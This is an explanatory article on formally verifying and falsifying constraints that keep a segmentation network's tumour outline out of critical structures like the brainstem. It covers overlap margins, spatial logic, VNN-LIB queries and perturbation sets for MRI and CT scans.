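# Formal verification and falsification of safety constraints for medical image segmentation networks

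## What does it mean to verify or falsify a safety constraint on a medical imaging model?

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Falsification is a search for an input in that set that breaks the condition. In medical imaging, most of these networks are segmentation networks, which assign a label such as tumour, kidney or background to every pixel of an image or every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan. The condition is that a certain label must never appear in a certain place.

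### A tumour outline next to the brainstem

To plan radiotherapy for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, software arranges the beams using outlines on the patient's scan, which mark the target for the dose and the organs at risk that the beams should spare. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* describes how doctors have traditionally drawn these outlines by hand, slowly and with a good deal of variation between doctors, and how commercial deep-learning tools are now entering clinical practice. An error in an outline carries over into the plan. If the target is drawn too small, part of the tumour gets too little dose, and if it is drawn too large, as *Contouring in transition* points out, healthy tissue gets too much.

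A target drawn too large is dangerous if it extends into the brainstem, which helps control the cranial nerves, the heart and breathing. The review *Dose–volume constraints for head‐and‐neck cancer in carbon ion radiotherapy* describes radiation necrosis (tissue death) in the brainstem as rare but possibly fatal. Alrasheed, Aleid and colleagues (2024), in *Brainstem Toxicity Following Proton Beam Radiation Therapy in Pediatric Brain Tumors*, cite guidelines under which the whole brainstem tolerates 54 gray, the unit of absorbed dose, and small parts of it up to 59 gray, with a risk of severe injury below 5%. A glioblastoma plan of thirty sessions at 2 gray each delivers 60 gray, so labeling part of the brainstem as target instructs the software to give it more than it tolerates.

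Brainstem injury is uncommon today. Alrasheed and colleagues pooled eleven studies covering 2,210 children treated with protons and found brainstem toxicity in 1.8%. But those treatments generally kept to limits on the brainstem dose, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk from a misplaced target.

Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of random outliers in auto-segmented targets on radiotherapy treatment plans*, measured the effect on the plan directly. They took one glioblastoma patient, added small false islands to the target by hand, and had the software plan the treatment again. One series of islands lay inside the brainstem, and the brainstem dose rose with the size of the island. The software sent no dose to islands there smaller than about ten voxels of one cubic millimetre each, but larger ones received 80 to 90% of the prescribed dose. The team then used five trained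 networks, and a majority vote among them, to outline the tumours of twenty more patients. Of the 120 resulting planning targets, 56 contained at least one false island. Poel and colleagues caution that the dose figures hold for one planning system and one set of priorities within it.

### From scan to mask

*Model-Based and Data-Driven Strategies in Medical Image Computing* (Rueckert and Schnabel, 2019) describes segmentation as turning an image of pixel intensities into an image of pixel labels. A segmentation network computes a raw score, or logit, for every label at every voxel. It then assigns each voxel the label with the highest logit, and the labels for the whole scan form the mask.

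Suppose the logits at one voxel are 3.1 for brainstem, 2.4 for tumour and −1.0 for background. The mask labels the voxel brainstem but doesn't show how close the top two logits are. If slight noise in the scan lowers the brainstem logit by 0.4 and raises the tumour logit by 0.4, tumour leads by 2.8 to 2.7 and the label changes to tumour.

The usual medical design is the U-Net, and the networks of Poel and colleagues belong to this family. Its basic operation is convolution, in which a small grid of weights slides over the scan. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, so the network can detect a learned pattern anywhere in the scan. An activation function follows the convolution, typically the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. Without it,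 a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear formula. On the way down the "U", downsampling shrinks the image step by step, usually halving each side, so later convolutions take in more of the anatomy. On the way up, upsampling enlarges it again. Shrinking loses fine detail, so skip connections copy the intermediate results from each level on the way down to the matching level on the way up. A last layer converts the results at each voxel into logits. The logits at a brainstem voxel depend on a wide stretch of the surrounding scan, which matters for safety because a disturbance some distance away can change the label there.

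### What a high Dice score leaves open

The usual measure of a mask's quality is the Dice score. It compares the network's region A with a reference region B that an expert has drawn, and *An automatic multi-tissue human fetal brain segmentation benchmark* gives the formula:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the number of voxels in A, and A ∩ B is the part the two regions share. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

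The Dice score can rank a mask with forbidden voxels above one without them. Suppose a network labels every voxel of a 200,000-voxel organ correctly but also puts the organ's label on twenty voxels inside a neighbouring critical structure. It scores 400,000 / 400,020, or 0.99995. A second network stays clear of the critical structure but misses 2,000 voxels along the organ's far edge, where the omission may do little harm. It scores 0.995. If the organ were only 100 voxels in size, the same twenty wrong voxels would lower the first network's score to 0.91. *Organ Segmentation with Machine Learning Models* describes how a few wrong voxels sharply lower the score for a small organ but barely change it for a large one. Averaging over many patients dilutes the error further.

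An island of twenty voxels can be large enough to matter in planning. At one cubic millimetre per voxel, it is about twice the size that Poel's planning software ignored. Clinics also add a safety margin around the target before planning. With the 3 mm margin that Poel and colleagues used, a roughly round island of 20 cubic millimetres grows to about 430 cubic millimetres.

Distance measures help only partly. A common one, HD95, is the distance within which 95% of the boundary points on one outline lie from the other outline. It does expose gross errors. In *Consistency evaluation and performance optimization of deep learning-based auto-contouring for nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, two models drew tumour outlines with a mean HD95 of 16 and 22 mm over thirty patients, compared with roughly 4 to 6 mm for the brainstem. But HD95 excludes the worst 5% of points. A 200,000-voxel organ has well over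 ten thousand surface voxels, so twenty stray voxels would fall within the excluded 5%.

Poel and colleagues also tested this on treatment plans. For five patients, they made pairs of targets with the same Dice score, one with a false island and one without. In all five, the plan for the target without the island came closer to the reference plan's dose distribution.

### A property and its three possible results

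A safety property requires a network's output to meet one condition whenever its input meets another. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) represents these conditions as a pair of sets, X for inputs and Y for outputs. The network f satisfies the property if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, and any x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y is a counterexample. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an example in which f(x) = x, the input condition is |x − 1| ≤ 0.1, and the output condition is f(x) ≥ 1. The property is false because the input 0.99 meets the first condition but not the second. With the weaker output condition f(x) ≥ 0.9, the property would hold for every input in the interval, including those nobody has tested.

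For the tumour outline, the input condition could admit every version of one patient's scan in which each voxel's brightness is within 1% of the original. These scans form a perturbation set. The output condition is a forbidden-overlap constraint, which means that no voxel of the brainstem receives the tumour label. Checking every scan in the set individually is infeasible, because even if each of a million voxels could take only two values, there would be 2^1,000,000 scans to run.

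Boetius and colleagues replace the yes-or-no output condition with a number that is zero or more exactly when the condition holds. The property is then true exactly when the minimum of this number over the whole input set is zero or more. Running the network on any scan in the set gives an upper bound on that minimum. A single negative result therefore refutes the property, but proving it requires a lower bound of at least zero, which testing individual scans doesn't provide.

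An attempt at verification can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown", which means that time ran out or the computed lower bound was too low to decide. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual contest scores these results. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times in 16. The contest's benchmarks include aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and traffic signs, but no medical imaging task.

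When two tools disagree, the organisers take the counterexample from the tool that reports a violation and run the network on it. One run is enough to check a counterexample, whereas a proof depends on a long computation being correct. The result of that run can still be unclear, because computers round numbers and two programs can evaluate the same network slightly differently. In 2026 the organisers accepted a counterexample as a refutation only if it met the original conditions exactly in a fixed reference program. If it missed by up to 0.0001 in the output, the tool was not penalised, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

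### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound when it never certifies a false claim. It is complete when it decides every case, given enough time and memory. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines the terms in nearly the same way, but its definition of soundness also requires every counterexample to be genuine. It defines a complete algorithm as one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

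A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Useful verifiers that are sound but incomplete compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be too wide. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each term computes a range of −1 to 1. It therefore answers "unknown" to the claim that the result stays below 0.5, even though the claim is true.

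A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 contest, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties of small image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. On one network, it timed out on 14%. The images were at most 64 by 64 pixels, whereas a brain scan can contain several million voxels.

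Papers define "soundness" and "completeness" differently. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines soundness as missing no violations and completeness as raising no false alarms, which is close to the definitions above. Boetius and colleagues call a program that searches for counterexamples "sound" if the ceilings are valid. By that definition, a falsifier is sound even though it can never prove that a property holds.

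### Testing, falsification and verification

| Method | What it examines | If a violation turns up | If none turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Scans held out from training | The network fails on a real scan | Violations are probably rare among similar scans |
| Falsification | Inputs that a search algorithm picks | The property is false | No violation was found; one may exist |
| Verification | The whole perturbation set | The property is false | With a proof, no violation exists in the set; without one, unknown |

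When testing finds no violations, how rare we can infer them to be depends on the number of scans. A network that breaks the constraint on one patient in ten has a 12% chance of showing no violations in twenty test patients (0.9 to the power of 20). The inference also assumes that the test scans resemble the ones the clinic will see. Testing has the advantage of using real patients, and it is the only one of the three that gives direct evidence of how often something goes wrong.

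Falsification deliberately searches for inputs likely to fail, so a counterexample shows that failure is possible but not how often it occurs. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) therefore treat finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*. A search that finds no counterexample may have missed one, so its result is not a proof. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 contest, includes properties with planted counterexamples that the standard search method has trouble finding, in order to catch verifiers that claim a proof where none is possible. SobolBox, a tool entered in the same contest, samples inputs, refines the most promising ones, and reports that a property holds when the outputs it has reached stay clear of a violation. Its description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

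Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, describes falsification as good for attacks but without guarantees, and uses "verification" only for methods that rule out counterexamples. A verifier rules them out only within the set of inputs it was given. A proof for brightness changes of up to 1% in one patient's scan does not cover a 2% change, a tilted head or another patient's scan.

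## How can a forbidden overlap be written as a precise constraint?

The rule that a tumour outline must stay out of the brainstem becomes precise once it refers only to logits. Let C be the set of voxels in the critical structure and t the target label. Write z_k(x, v) for the logit that the network computes for label k at voxel v of scan x. The forbidden-overlap constraint is then:

for every v in C, some label k ≠ t has z_k(x, v) > z_t(x, v)

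The constraint allows a brainstem voxel to have any label except treatment target. Labeling the voxel as background is an error, but it doesn't make the voxel part of the target. Many networks convert their logits into probabilities, usually with softmax, before choosing a label. Softmax doesn't change how the labels rank, so the constraint can use the logits directly.

### The overlap margin

At each voxel of C, subtract the target's logit from the highest of the other logits. This gives the lead over the target at that voxel. The overlap margin M(x) is the smallest lead anywhere in C:

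M(x) = min over v in C of [ (max over k ≠ t of z_k(x, v)) − z_t(x, v) ]

For a critical structure of only three voxels, the calculation could look like this:

| Voxel | Brainstem logit | Tumour logit | Background logit | Lead over tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The margin is 0.2, so the constraint holds, even though the network mislabels voxel 2 as background. If the tumour logit at voxel 3 rises to 2.3, the margin falls to −0.3 and the mask has a tumour voxel in the brainstem, however large the leads at the other voxels are.

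The constraint holds exactly when M(x) is positive. If M(x) is positive, every lead in C is at least that large, so every voxel in C has another label that scores higher than the target. Conversely, if every voxel in C has such a label, all the leads are positive, and so is M(x), because it is the smallest of finitely many leads.

A margin of exactly zero means the target ties for the highest logit somewhere in C. Software breaks these ties by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first label in its list. Counting ties as violations makes the constraint independent of that rule.

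The size of the margin is harder to interpret than its sign. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the margin by ten without changing any mask, so margins from two different networks are not comparable.

The constraint fails if there is a voxel v in C with z_t(x, v) ≥ z_k(x, v) for every other label k. This negation is an "or" over the voxels of C, true if the target wins or ties at any one of them. One such voxel in one scan is enough for a counterexample, so a proof has to show that no scan in the perturbation set contains one. Each voxel can be checked separately, because the smallest margin over all scans equals the smallest worst-case lead at any single voxel.

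### Where the critical structure comes from

Most segmentation networks give each voxel a single label, so the tumour and brainstem regions in one of their masks can never overlap, however badly the network performs. If C is the network's own brainstem region, the brainstem logit is the highest at every voxel of C, so the constraint always holds and proving it is pointless. The constraint can be violated only if C comes from another source or the network can give one voxel several labels.

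A clinician's contour is the simplest source, because C is then a fixed list of voxels. But someone has to draw it for each patient, and Belmonte, Ciancia and colleagues (2018) note in *VoxLogicA* that manual outlines vary significantly where brightness changes gradually between neighbouring tissues. To account for this variation, C can be the union of several doctors' contours. Adding voxels to C never raises the margin, so a proof for the union also covers each separate contour. However, some tumours grow into the brainstem, and for those patients forbidding overlap with the whole brainstem would be medically wrong.

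A second network can supply C without taking up a doctor's time. But C then depends on the scan, and the constraint has to cover every voxel of the scan. The first network must not choose "tumour" at any voxel where the second chooses "brainstem". If the second network misses part of the brainstem, the constraint does not protect that part. Two networks trained on similar data may also make the same mistake in the same place.

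Some networks instead decide each label independently, for example by assigning every label whose logit is above zero. One voxel can then be labelled both tumour and brainstem. The constraint requires at least one of the two logits to be negative at every voxel, so the margin becomes the minimum over all voxels of −min(z_tumour, z_brainstem). A proof would show that the two predicted regions never overlap, but both could still be in the wrong place.

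### An empty mask satisfies the constraint

A network could ignore the scan and always give background a logit of 1 and every other label a logit of 0. Its overlap margin would then be 1 for every possible scan. A verifier could quickly prove that this network satisfies the forbidden-overlap constraint, even though it never detects a tumour.

The constraint therefore needs a companion requirement that the target be covered. Let K be a set of voxels that certainly belong to the tumour. At each voxel of K, the target's logit must be higher than every other logit. The margin of this requirement is the smallest difference, across K, between the target's logit and the highest other logit. The network meets both requirements when both margins are positive. K could contain only the voxels at least 3 mm inside an expert's tumour contour, because the outermost voxels are debatable and including them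 would make the requirement too strict. If K and C share a voxel, no network can satisfy both requirements.

Another possible companion is a minimum overlap with a reference region. Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, use this idea for networks that draw boxes around objects. They require the area shared by the detected and true boxes, divided by the area the two cover together, to exceed a threshold τ. For a mask's target region A and a fixed reference region B, the condition that this ratio be at least τ is equivalent to:

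|A ∩ B| − τ |A \ B| ≥ τ |B|

Here A \ B is the part of A outside B. The condition depends only on the number of target voxels inside B and the number outside it. Raviv and colleagues also warn against checking only the total number of detected objects, because a missed object and a false one cancel out. Checking only the total volume of a tumour mask has the same flaw, since a mask of the right size can be in the wrong place.

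### Variants and what they cost

A safety distance keeps a minimum gap, such as 3 mm, between the target and the critical structure C. The same kind of constraint can express this if we enlarge C by 3 mm and require a positive overlap margin on the larger set. The constraint then covers more voxels, so a roughly round structure of 25,000 voxels of one cubic millimetre each grows to about 40,000. Belmonte and colleagues point out that voxels in medical images are usually not cubes, so the enlargement must use real distances. If voxels measure 1 mm within a slice and 3 mm between slices, 3 mm spans three voxels within a slice but only one between slices.

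Containment requires the target to stay inside an allowed region, such as the brain. It is a forbidden overlap in which C is everything outside that region. If the network gives each voxel only one label, the allowed region again has to come from another source. Otherwise, "kidney tumour lies within kidney" is false for every nonempty tumour mask, because a voxel labeled tumour cannot also be labeled kidney.

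A rule that tolerates a small overlap volume is much harder to encode. The reason to allow one is practical, since the planning software Poel and colleagues tested sent no dose to islands smaller than about ten voxels. If the rule allows up to ten target voxels in C, a violation is any set of eleven voxels in C that all carry the target label. With 25,000 voxels in C, there are about 6 × 10^40 such sets, far too many to list in an "or".

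Counting the violating voxels inside the network avoids the list. For each voxel of C, extra layers can compute a number that equals 1 when the lead over the target is zero or negative, falls steadily to 0 as the lead rises to 0.1, and stays at 0 beyond that. The sum is always at least the number of violating voxels, so the rule holds if a verifier proves that the sum never exceeds ten. However, leads between 0 and 0.1 inflate the sum, so a true rule may become unprovable.

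A benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) also makes a count the network's output. It uses simplified U-Nets that outline cars in images of 31 by 47 pixels. Each network takes a mask produced by the model as an extra input channel and outputs the number of pixels where its prediction matches this mask. The property requires this number to stay above 1,314 of 1,457, or about 90%. A single threshold is easy to state but would be a poor rule for a small tumour, because a network could miss a tumour of 100 pixels entirely and still pass with 1,357 correct pixels.

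A connectedness constraint requires the target to be one piece, which would exclude the stray islands that Poel and colleagues studied. No voxel-by-voxel margin can express it, because whether two parts of the target are joined depends on the voxels between them. One way to encode it is to start from a seed voxel in the target and repeatedly add every neighbouring target voxel until nothing changes. Each round becomes another layer over the whole scan. A straight target 60 voxels long needs 59 rounds if the seed is at one end, and a winding target needs more. The constraint would also reject a correct segmentation of a patient with two separate tumours.

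The constraint so far treats a single target voxel at the edge of the brainstem the same as a large cluster of them at its centre. *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) replaces the choice between safe and unsafe with a hierarchy of acceptable outputs. In the paper's example, a robot reads a road sign, and a verifier computes that the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so the verifier can't determine which sign the network will choose. It can still prove that the network will choose one of the two, and both are in the group of safety-critical signs.

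Marzari and colleagues claim that checking several levels takes no more effort in the worst case than the usual yes-or-no check. The problem remains NP-hard, so every known exact method can take exponentially long. The analyst has to choose the hierarchy. For the brainstem, one level could forbid target voxels anywhere in C, and a weaker level could forbid only those more than 2 mm below its surface. Both levels use the same leads, because the weaker level's margin is a minimum over a subset of the same voxels.

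### Spatial logic

The Spatial Logic for Closure Spaces (SLCS) is a formal language for statements about regions, paths and distances. According to *Spatial Model Checking of Images via Minimised Models and Branching Bisimilarity* (2026), it dates from 2014, with further development in 2016. Its starting point is a closure operator, here written cl, which takes a set of points and returns a set that contains it. The operator must satisfy three rules:

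- cl(∅) = ∅
- A ⊆ cl(A)
- cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

In a scan, the points are voxels, and cl(A) is A plus all the voxels adjacent to it. Applying cl again adds another layer of neighbours, whereas in ordinary topology a second application changes nothing. The user chooses which voxels count as adjacent. Belmonte and colleagues describe two choices for 2D images, either four neighbours per pixel or eight, including the diagonals. Two regions that meet only at a corner are separate under the first choice and joined under the second.

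SLCS builds formulas from basic properties such as "target" and "critical", each true at some voxels and false at others. *VoxLogicA2* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating such formulas on medical images, gives the current grammar:

Φ ::= a | ⊤ | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | ρ Φ[Φ] | D^I Φ

Here a is a basic property, ⊤ is always true, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The other two operators describe space:

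- **Reachability:** ρ Φ1[Φ2] is true at a voxel if a path of adjacent voxels leads from it to a voxel where Φ1 is true, and Φ2 is true at every voxel strictly between the two ends.
- **Distance:** D^I Φ is true at a voxel if its distance to the nearest voxel where Φ is true lies in the interval I.

The formula touch(Φ1, Φ2), defined as Φ1 ∧ ρ Φ2[Φ1], is true at the voxels of Φ1 from which a path through Φ1 leads to Φ2. Each requirement below holds when no voxel of the scan satisfies the formula beside it.

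| Requirement | Formula that no voxel may satisfy |
|---|---|
| Forbidden overlap | target ∧ critical |
| Safety distance of 3 mm | target ∧ D^[0,3) critical |
| Target does not touch the critical structure | touch(target, critical) |
| Containment | target ∧ ¬allowed |
| One piece, given a seed voxel labeled target | target ∧ ¬ρ seed[target] |

The touch formula selects the whole of every piece of the target that enters or borders C, including voxels far from C. It does not select separate islands elsewhere. This helps someone reviewing a mask see whether the main tumour outline or a stray island has reached the brainstem. But the yes-or-no requirement that the target not touch C is equivalent to forbidding overlap between the target and C enlarged by one layer of neighbours, so it can be written without encoding paths.

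Whether a segmentation satisfies a safety-distance formula can depend on how the software measures distance. *Using Spatial Logic and Model Checking for Nevus Segmentation* (2020), a paper on outlining moles, uses Manhattan distance, which adds the distances along each axis. *Spatial Logics and Model Checking for Medical Imaging (Extended Version)* (2018) covers straight-line and shortest-path distance. Suppose a target voxel is 2 mm to the right of the nearest brainstem voxel and 2 mm above it. The straight-line distance is about 2.8 mm, which violates a 3 mm minimum, but the Manhattan distance is 4 mm, which satisfies it.

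An empty mask satisfies the first four requirements in the table. This remains true if the safety distance is measured from the brainstem to the target, as critical ∧ D^[0,3) target, because SLCS defines the distance to an empty set as infinite. The last requirement excludes the empty mask only because it assumes that the seed voxel has the target label.

These formulas apply to one finished mask. To prove that they hold over a perturbation set, a verifier needs them in terms of logits. When C and the allowed region are fixed, software can compute the forbidden voxels in advance, and forbidden overlap, safety distance and containment all become conditions on an overlap margin. Software cannot do the same for connectedness, because the paths run through the target region, which changes with the scan.

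### What the VNN-LIB format can state

Verification tools usually read the network from an ONNX file, a common format for trained networks, and the property from a VNN-LIB file. Daggitt (2025) announced the current version of VNN-LIB in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Version 1.0 had no formal syntax, and tools implemented incompatible variants of it, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) attribute the neglect of matters like formal syntax to the field's focus on efficient algorithms.

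A VNN-LIB query declares the network's inputs and outputs and lists conditions on them. It asks whether any input satisfies all the conditions at once. To check a safety constraint, the user therefore writes down its violation. If the tool finds an input, that input is a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the constraint is proved. For a network with labels 0, 1 (tumour) and 2 (brainstem), the output condition for a two-voxel C would be:

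```
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y[1,40,52,61] Y[0,40,52,61])
       (>= Y[1,40,52,61] Y[2,40,52,61]))
  (and (>= Y[1,40,52,62] Y[0,40,52,62])
       (>= Y[1,40,52,62] Y[2,40,52,62]))))
```

Y is the array of logits, indexed first by label and then by the voxel's three coordinates. Each "and" is true when the tumour logit is at least as large as every other label's logit at one voxel, and the "or" is true when this holds at any of the listed voxels. The query must also contain the input conditions that describe the perturbation set.

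The language has "and", "or", six comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. It has no "for every", so a condition on 25,000 voxels must list every voxel, which takes 50,000 comparisons when there are three labels. It also has no maximum or counting operator. The maximum isn't needed here, because comparisons joined by "and" can state that the tumour score is at least as high as every other label's score. However, a constraint that tolerates a certain volume of overlap requires layers in the network that count the overlapping voxels.

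Not every tool accepts the full language. Tools often don't support "or", according to *Verifying a specification*, part of the documentation for Vehicle, a program that generates queries from a more readable specification. The user, or Vehicle, then has to split the property into several queries. For a forbidden overlap, this means one query per voxel of C, and the constraint is proved only if none returns a counterexample. On one machine, 25,000 queries take about seven hours at one second each, or 289 days at 1,000 seconds each.

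The alternative is to compute the overlap margin inside the network. The larger of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), and the smaller equals a − ReLU(a − b), so a few extra layers can reduce all the logits to the single number M(x). The query then has only one output condition, M(x) ≤ 0, but the verifier must also analyse the operations in the extra layers. Raviv and colleagues describe the same choice for object detection between querying a network's raw outputs and encoding the property as extra layers.

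Version 2.0 also makes it easier to take C from a second network. Version 1.0 supported only one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge two networks into one file first. A query can now declare both networks, require their inputs to be equal, and test whether any voxel is labelled tumour by one and brainstem by the other. Requiring equal inputs takes a separate condition for every voxel of the scan, because the format can compare only single elements.

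A query in version 2.0 must also state which type of number it uses. Many verifiers treat a network's rounded numbers, such as 32-bit floats, as exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues therefore added a type called "real". By choosing it, the user accepts that rounding may make the answer wrong. This matters when the proved minimum of the overlap margin is barely above zero, because a lower bound of 0.0000001 in exact arithmetic doesn't rule out a tie or a violation when the hospital's computer runs the network.

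## Which changes to a scan should the constraint survive?

A clinic would like the forbidden-overlap constraint to hold for every scan its machines could produce. A verifier needs those scans described as conditions on voxel values, and nobody knows how to describe realistic scans that way. Verification therefore usually starts from one real scan and covers a perturbation set around it. The choice of set determines what a proof covers and whether a counterexample could occur in practice.

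### Why "all realistic scans" has no formula

Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe this specification problem for self-driving cars in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020). They studied a network Audi developed that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from a camera image. They wanted to prove, for example, that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. The output condition is easy to write, but they call it practically impossible to express "the road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on pixels, and "an MRI scan of an adult head" is no easier to express that way.

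Limiting each voxel's brightness separately is much too loose. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the widest limits allow every image, including random static. Cheng and colleagues report that verification with these limits always produced counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture. Narrower limits don't help much, because the same position can be bone in one patient and brain in another.

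Linear conditions that link voxels to one another also fail to exclude unrealistic scans. A set defined by linear inequalities joined with "and" is convex, so it contains the average of any two of its members. If it contains head scans from two patients, it must also contain their average, an image with two skull outlines.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the missing formula with a second network, a classifier trained to recognise right-hand bends from the values in the main network's late layers. The verifier searched for values in those layers that would make the classifier detect a right-hand bend while the main network steered the wrong way. To exclude unrealistic values, they limited the search to the range that the training images produced, so a monitor must check during driving that the values from new images stay in that range. Under these conditions, they proved that the network never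 suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight.

Such a proof doesn't cover bends in the road that the classifier fails to recognise. For some features, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the late layers no longer contained information about those features.

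Another approach places an image generator in front of the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator produces a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier varies only those five numbers, so a proof covers every image the generator can make from them, but not any other images a real camera may take.

If the set is a neighbourhood of one scan, neither the classifier nor the generator is needed. The original scan is real, a doctor can outline the brainstem on it, and every other member of the set differs from it in a stated way. However, each patient needs a separate proof.

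The neighbourhood should exclude changes that alter the correct segmentation. If its limits allow a convincing tumour to be added to the brainstem, a network would be right to label it as tumour. The neighbourhood should also keep the anatomy in place, because rotating the head would move the brainstem away from the voxels in the fixed list C.

### Six perturbation sets

In the table, x_i is the original brightness at voxel i, scaled to between 0 and 1. If a change would push a value outside this range, the software clips it to 0 or 1.

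| Change | New brightness at voxel i | Numbers free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | x_i + δ_i, with each δ_i between −ε and ε | One per voxel |
| Brightness shift | x_i + β, with β between −b and b | 1 |
| Gamma change | x_i^γ, with γ between γ_min and γ_max | 1 |
| MRI bias field | x_i · B(i), with B a smooth function of position | 16 for a cubic polynomial in 2D, 64 in 3D |
| CT beam hardening | x_i − a · h_i, with a between 0 and a_max and h a fixed image | 1 |
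| Local patch | Any value from 0 to 1 inside the patch, x_i outside it | One per voxel of the patch |

**Independent noise** is the standard set of changes in neural network verification. It is also called the L∞ (L-infinity) set because it limits the largest change at any voxel. Writing it in a VNN-LIB file takes two inequalities per voxel, and verification tools accept it directly.

Real noise has no hard limit. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) notes that background noise in MRI follows a Rician distribution, but simulates it with the simpler Gaussian one. In a million-voxel scan with Gaussian noise, about 2,700 voxels change by more than three standard deviations, so a set of allowed changes with that limit excludes practically every noisy scan. A limit of 5.5 standard deviations would include about 96% of them, but it would also include scans in which every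 voxel of the brainstem brightens by 5.5 standard deviations at once, which independent noise would essentially never produce.

**A brightness shift** adds the same number, β, to every voxel. Many segmentation pipelines first subtract the scan's mean brightness and divide by its standard deviation. The shift raises the mean by exactly β, so without clipping, this step removes the shift before the scan reaches the network. If the analyst applies the shift after this step instead, the set of shifted inputs contains some that a change in the scanner's overall brightness could not produce.

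**A gamma change** alters mid-grey voxels but leaves pure black and pure white unchanged. With γ between 0.8 and 1.2, a voxel at 0.5 can end up anywhere between about 0.44 and 0.57. VNN-LIB cannot express powers, so the gamma change has to be computed inside the network. For a fixed scan, x_i^γ equals exp(γ · ln x_i), and ln x_i is a known constant at every voxel above zero. One extra layer can multiply γ by these constants, and an exponential function then gives the new brightness, so the verifier must support exponentials.

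**A bias field** arises because the coils in an MRI scanner do not pick up signal equally well everywhere. *VHU-Net* (2025) gives the usual model, in which the observed image is the true image multiplied by the field, plus noise. According to *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis*, the variation is typically 10–20% across the image.

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, describe the field with a polynomial. For a two-dimensional image of n by m pixels and a cubic polynomial, it is:

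B(i, j) = sum over t = 0…3 and g = 0…3 of a_{t,g} · (i/n)^t · (j/m)^g

The image stays unchanged when a_{0,0} = 1 and the other fifteen coefficients are zero. Henriksen and Lomuscio also allow adding a second polynomial to the image. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) instead sets the field at a coarse grid of control points and interpolates smoothly between them.

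For a fixed scan, the new brightness is a linear function of the coefficients, so an extra layer in front of the network can compute the altered image from the sixteen coefficients. The layer's weights depend on the scan, so each scan needs its own layer. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a tool that analyses the robustness of classifiers with up to 11 million parameters to bias fields, using datasets that include MRI scans.

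Small limits on the coefficients can still allow large changes in brightness in parts of the scan. A benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* used sixteen parameters with a limit of 0.06 each. In the polynomial above, every term equals 1 at the corner where i = n and j = m, so sixteen changes of 0.06 could add up to a 96% change in brightness there. Near the opposite corner, the largest change would be about 6%.

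**Beam hardening** occurs in CT because an X-ray beam contains photons of many energies. Tissue absorbs the low-energy photons first, so the remaining beam is more penetrating. Suppose tissue absorbs half the photons at a rate of 0.15 per centimetre and the other half at 0.25. A scanner that assumes the average rate of 0.2 expects a total attenuation of 1 along a 5 cm path and 4 along a 20 cm path. The actual values are about 0.97 and 3.57, which are 3% and 11% lower than expected. Because the shortfall is larger on longer paths, the middle of a thick body part looks too dark.

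If the expected attenuation along a ray is p, the measured attenuation is approximately p − a·p², where a depends on the spread of photon energies. Filtered back projection, the standard reconstruction method, is linear, so the reconstructed scan is x − a·h, where x and h are the images reconstructed from p and p². Bone and soft tissue harden the beam differently, so a more accurate model needs more terms.

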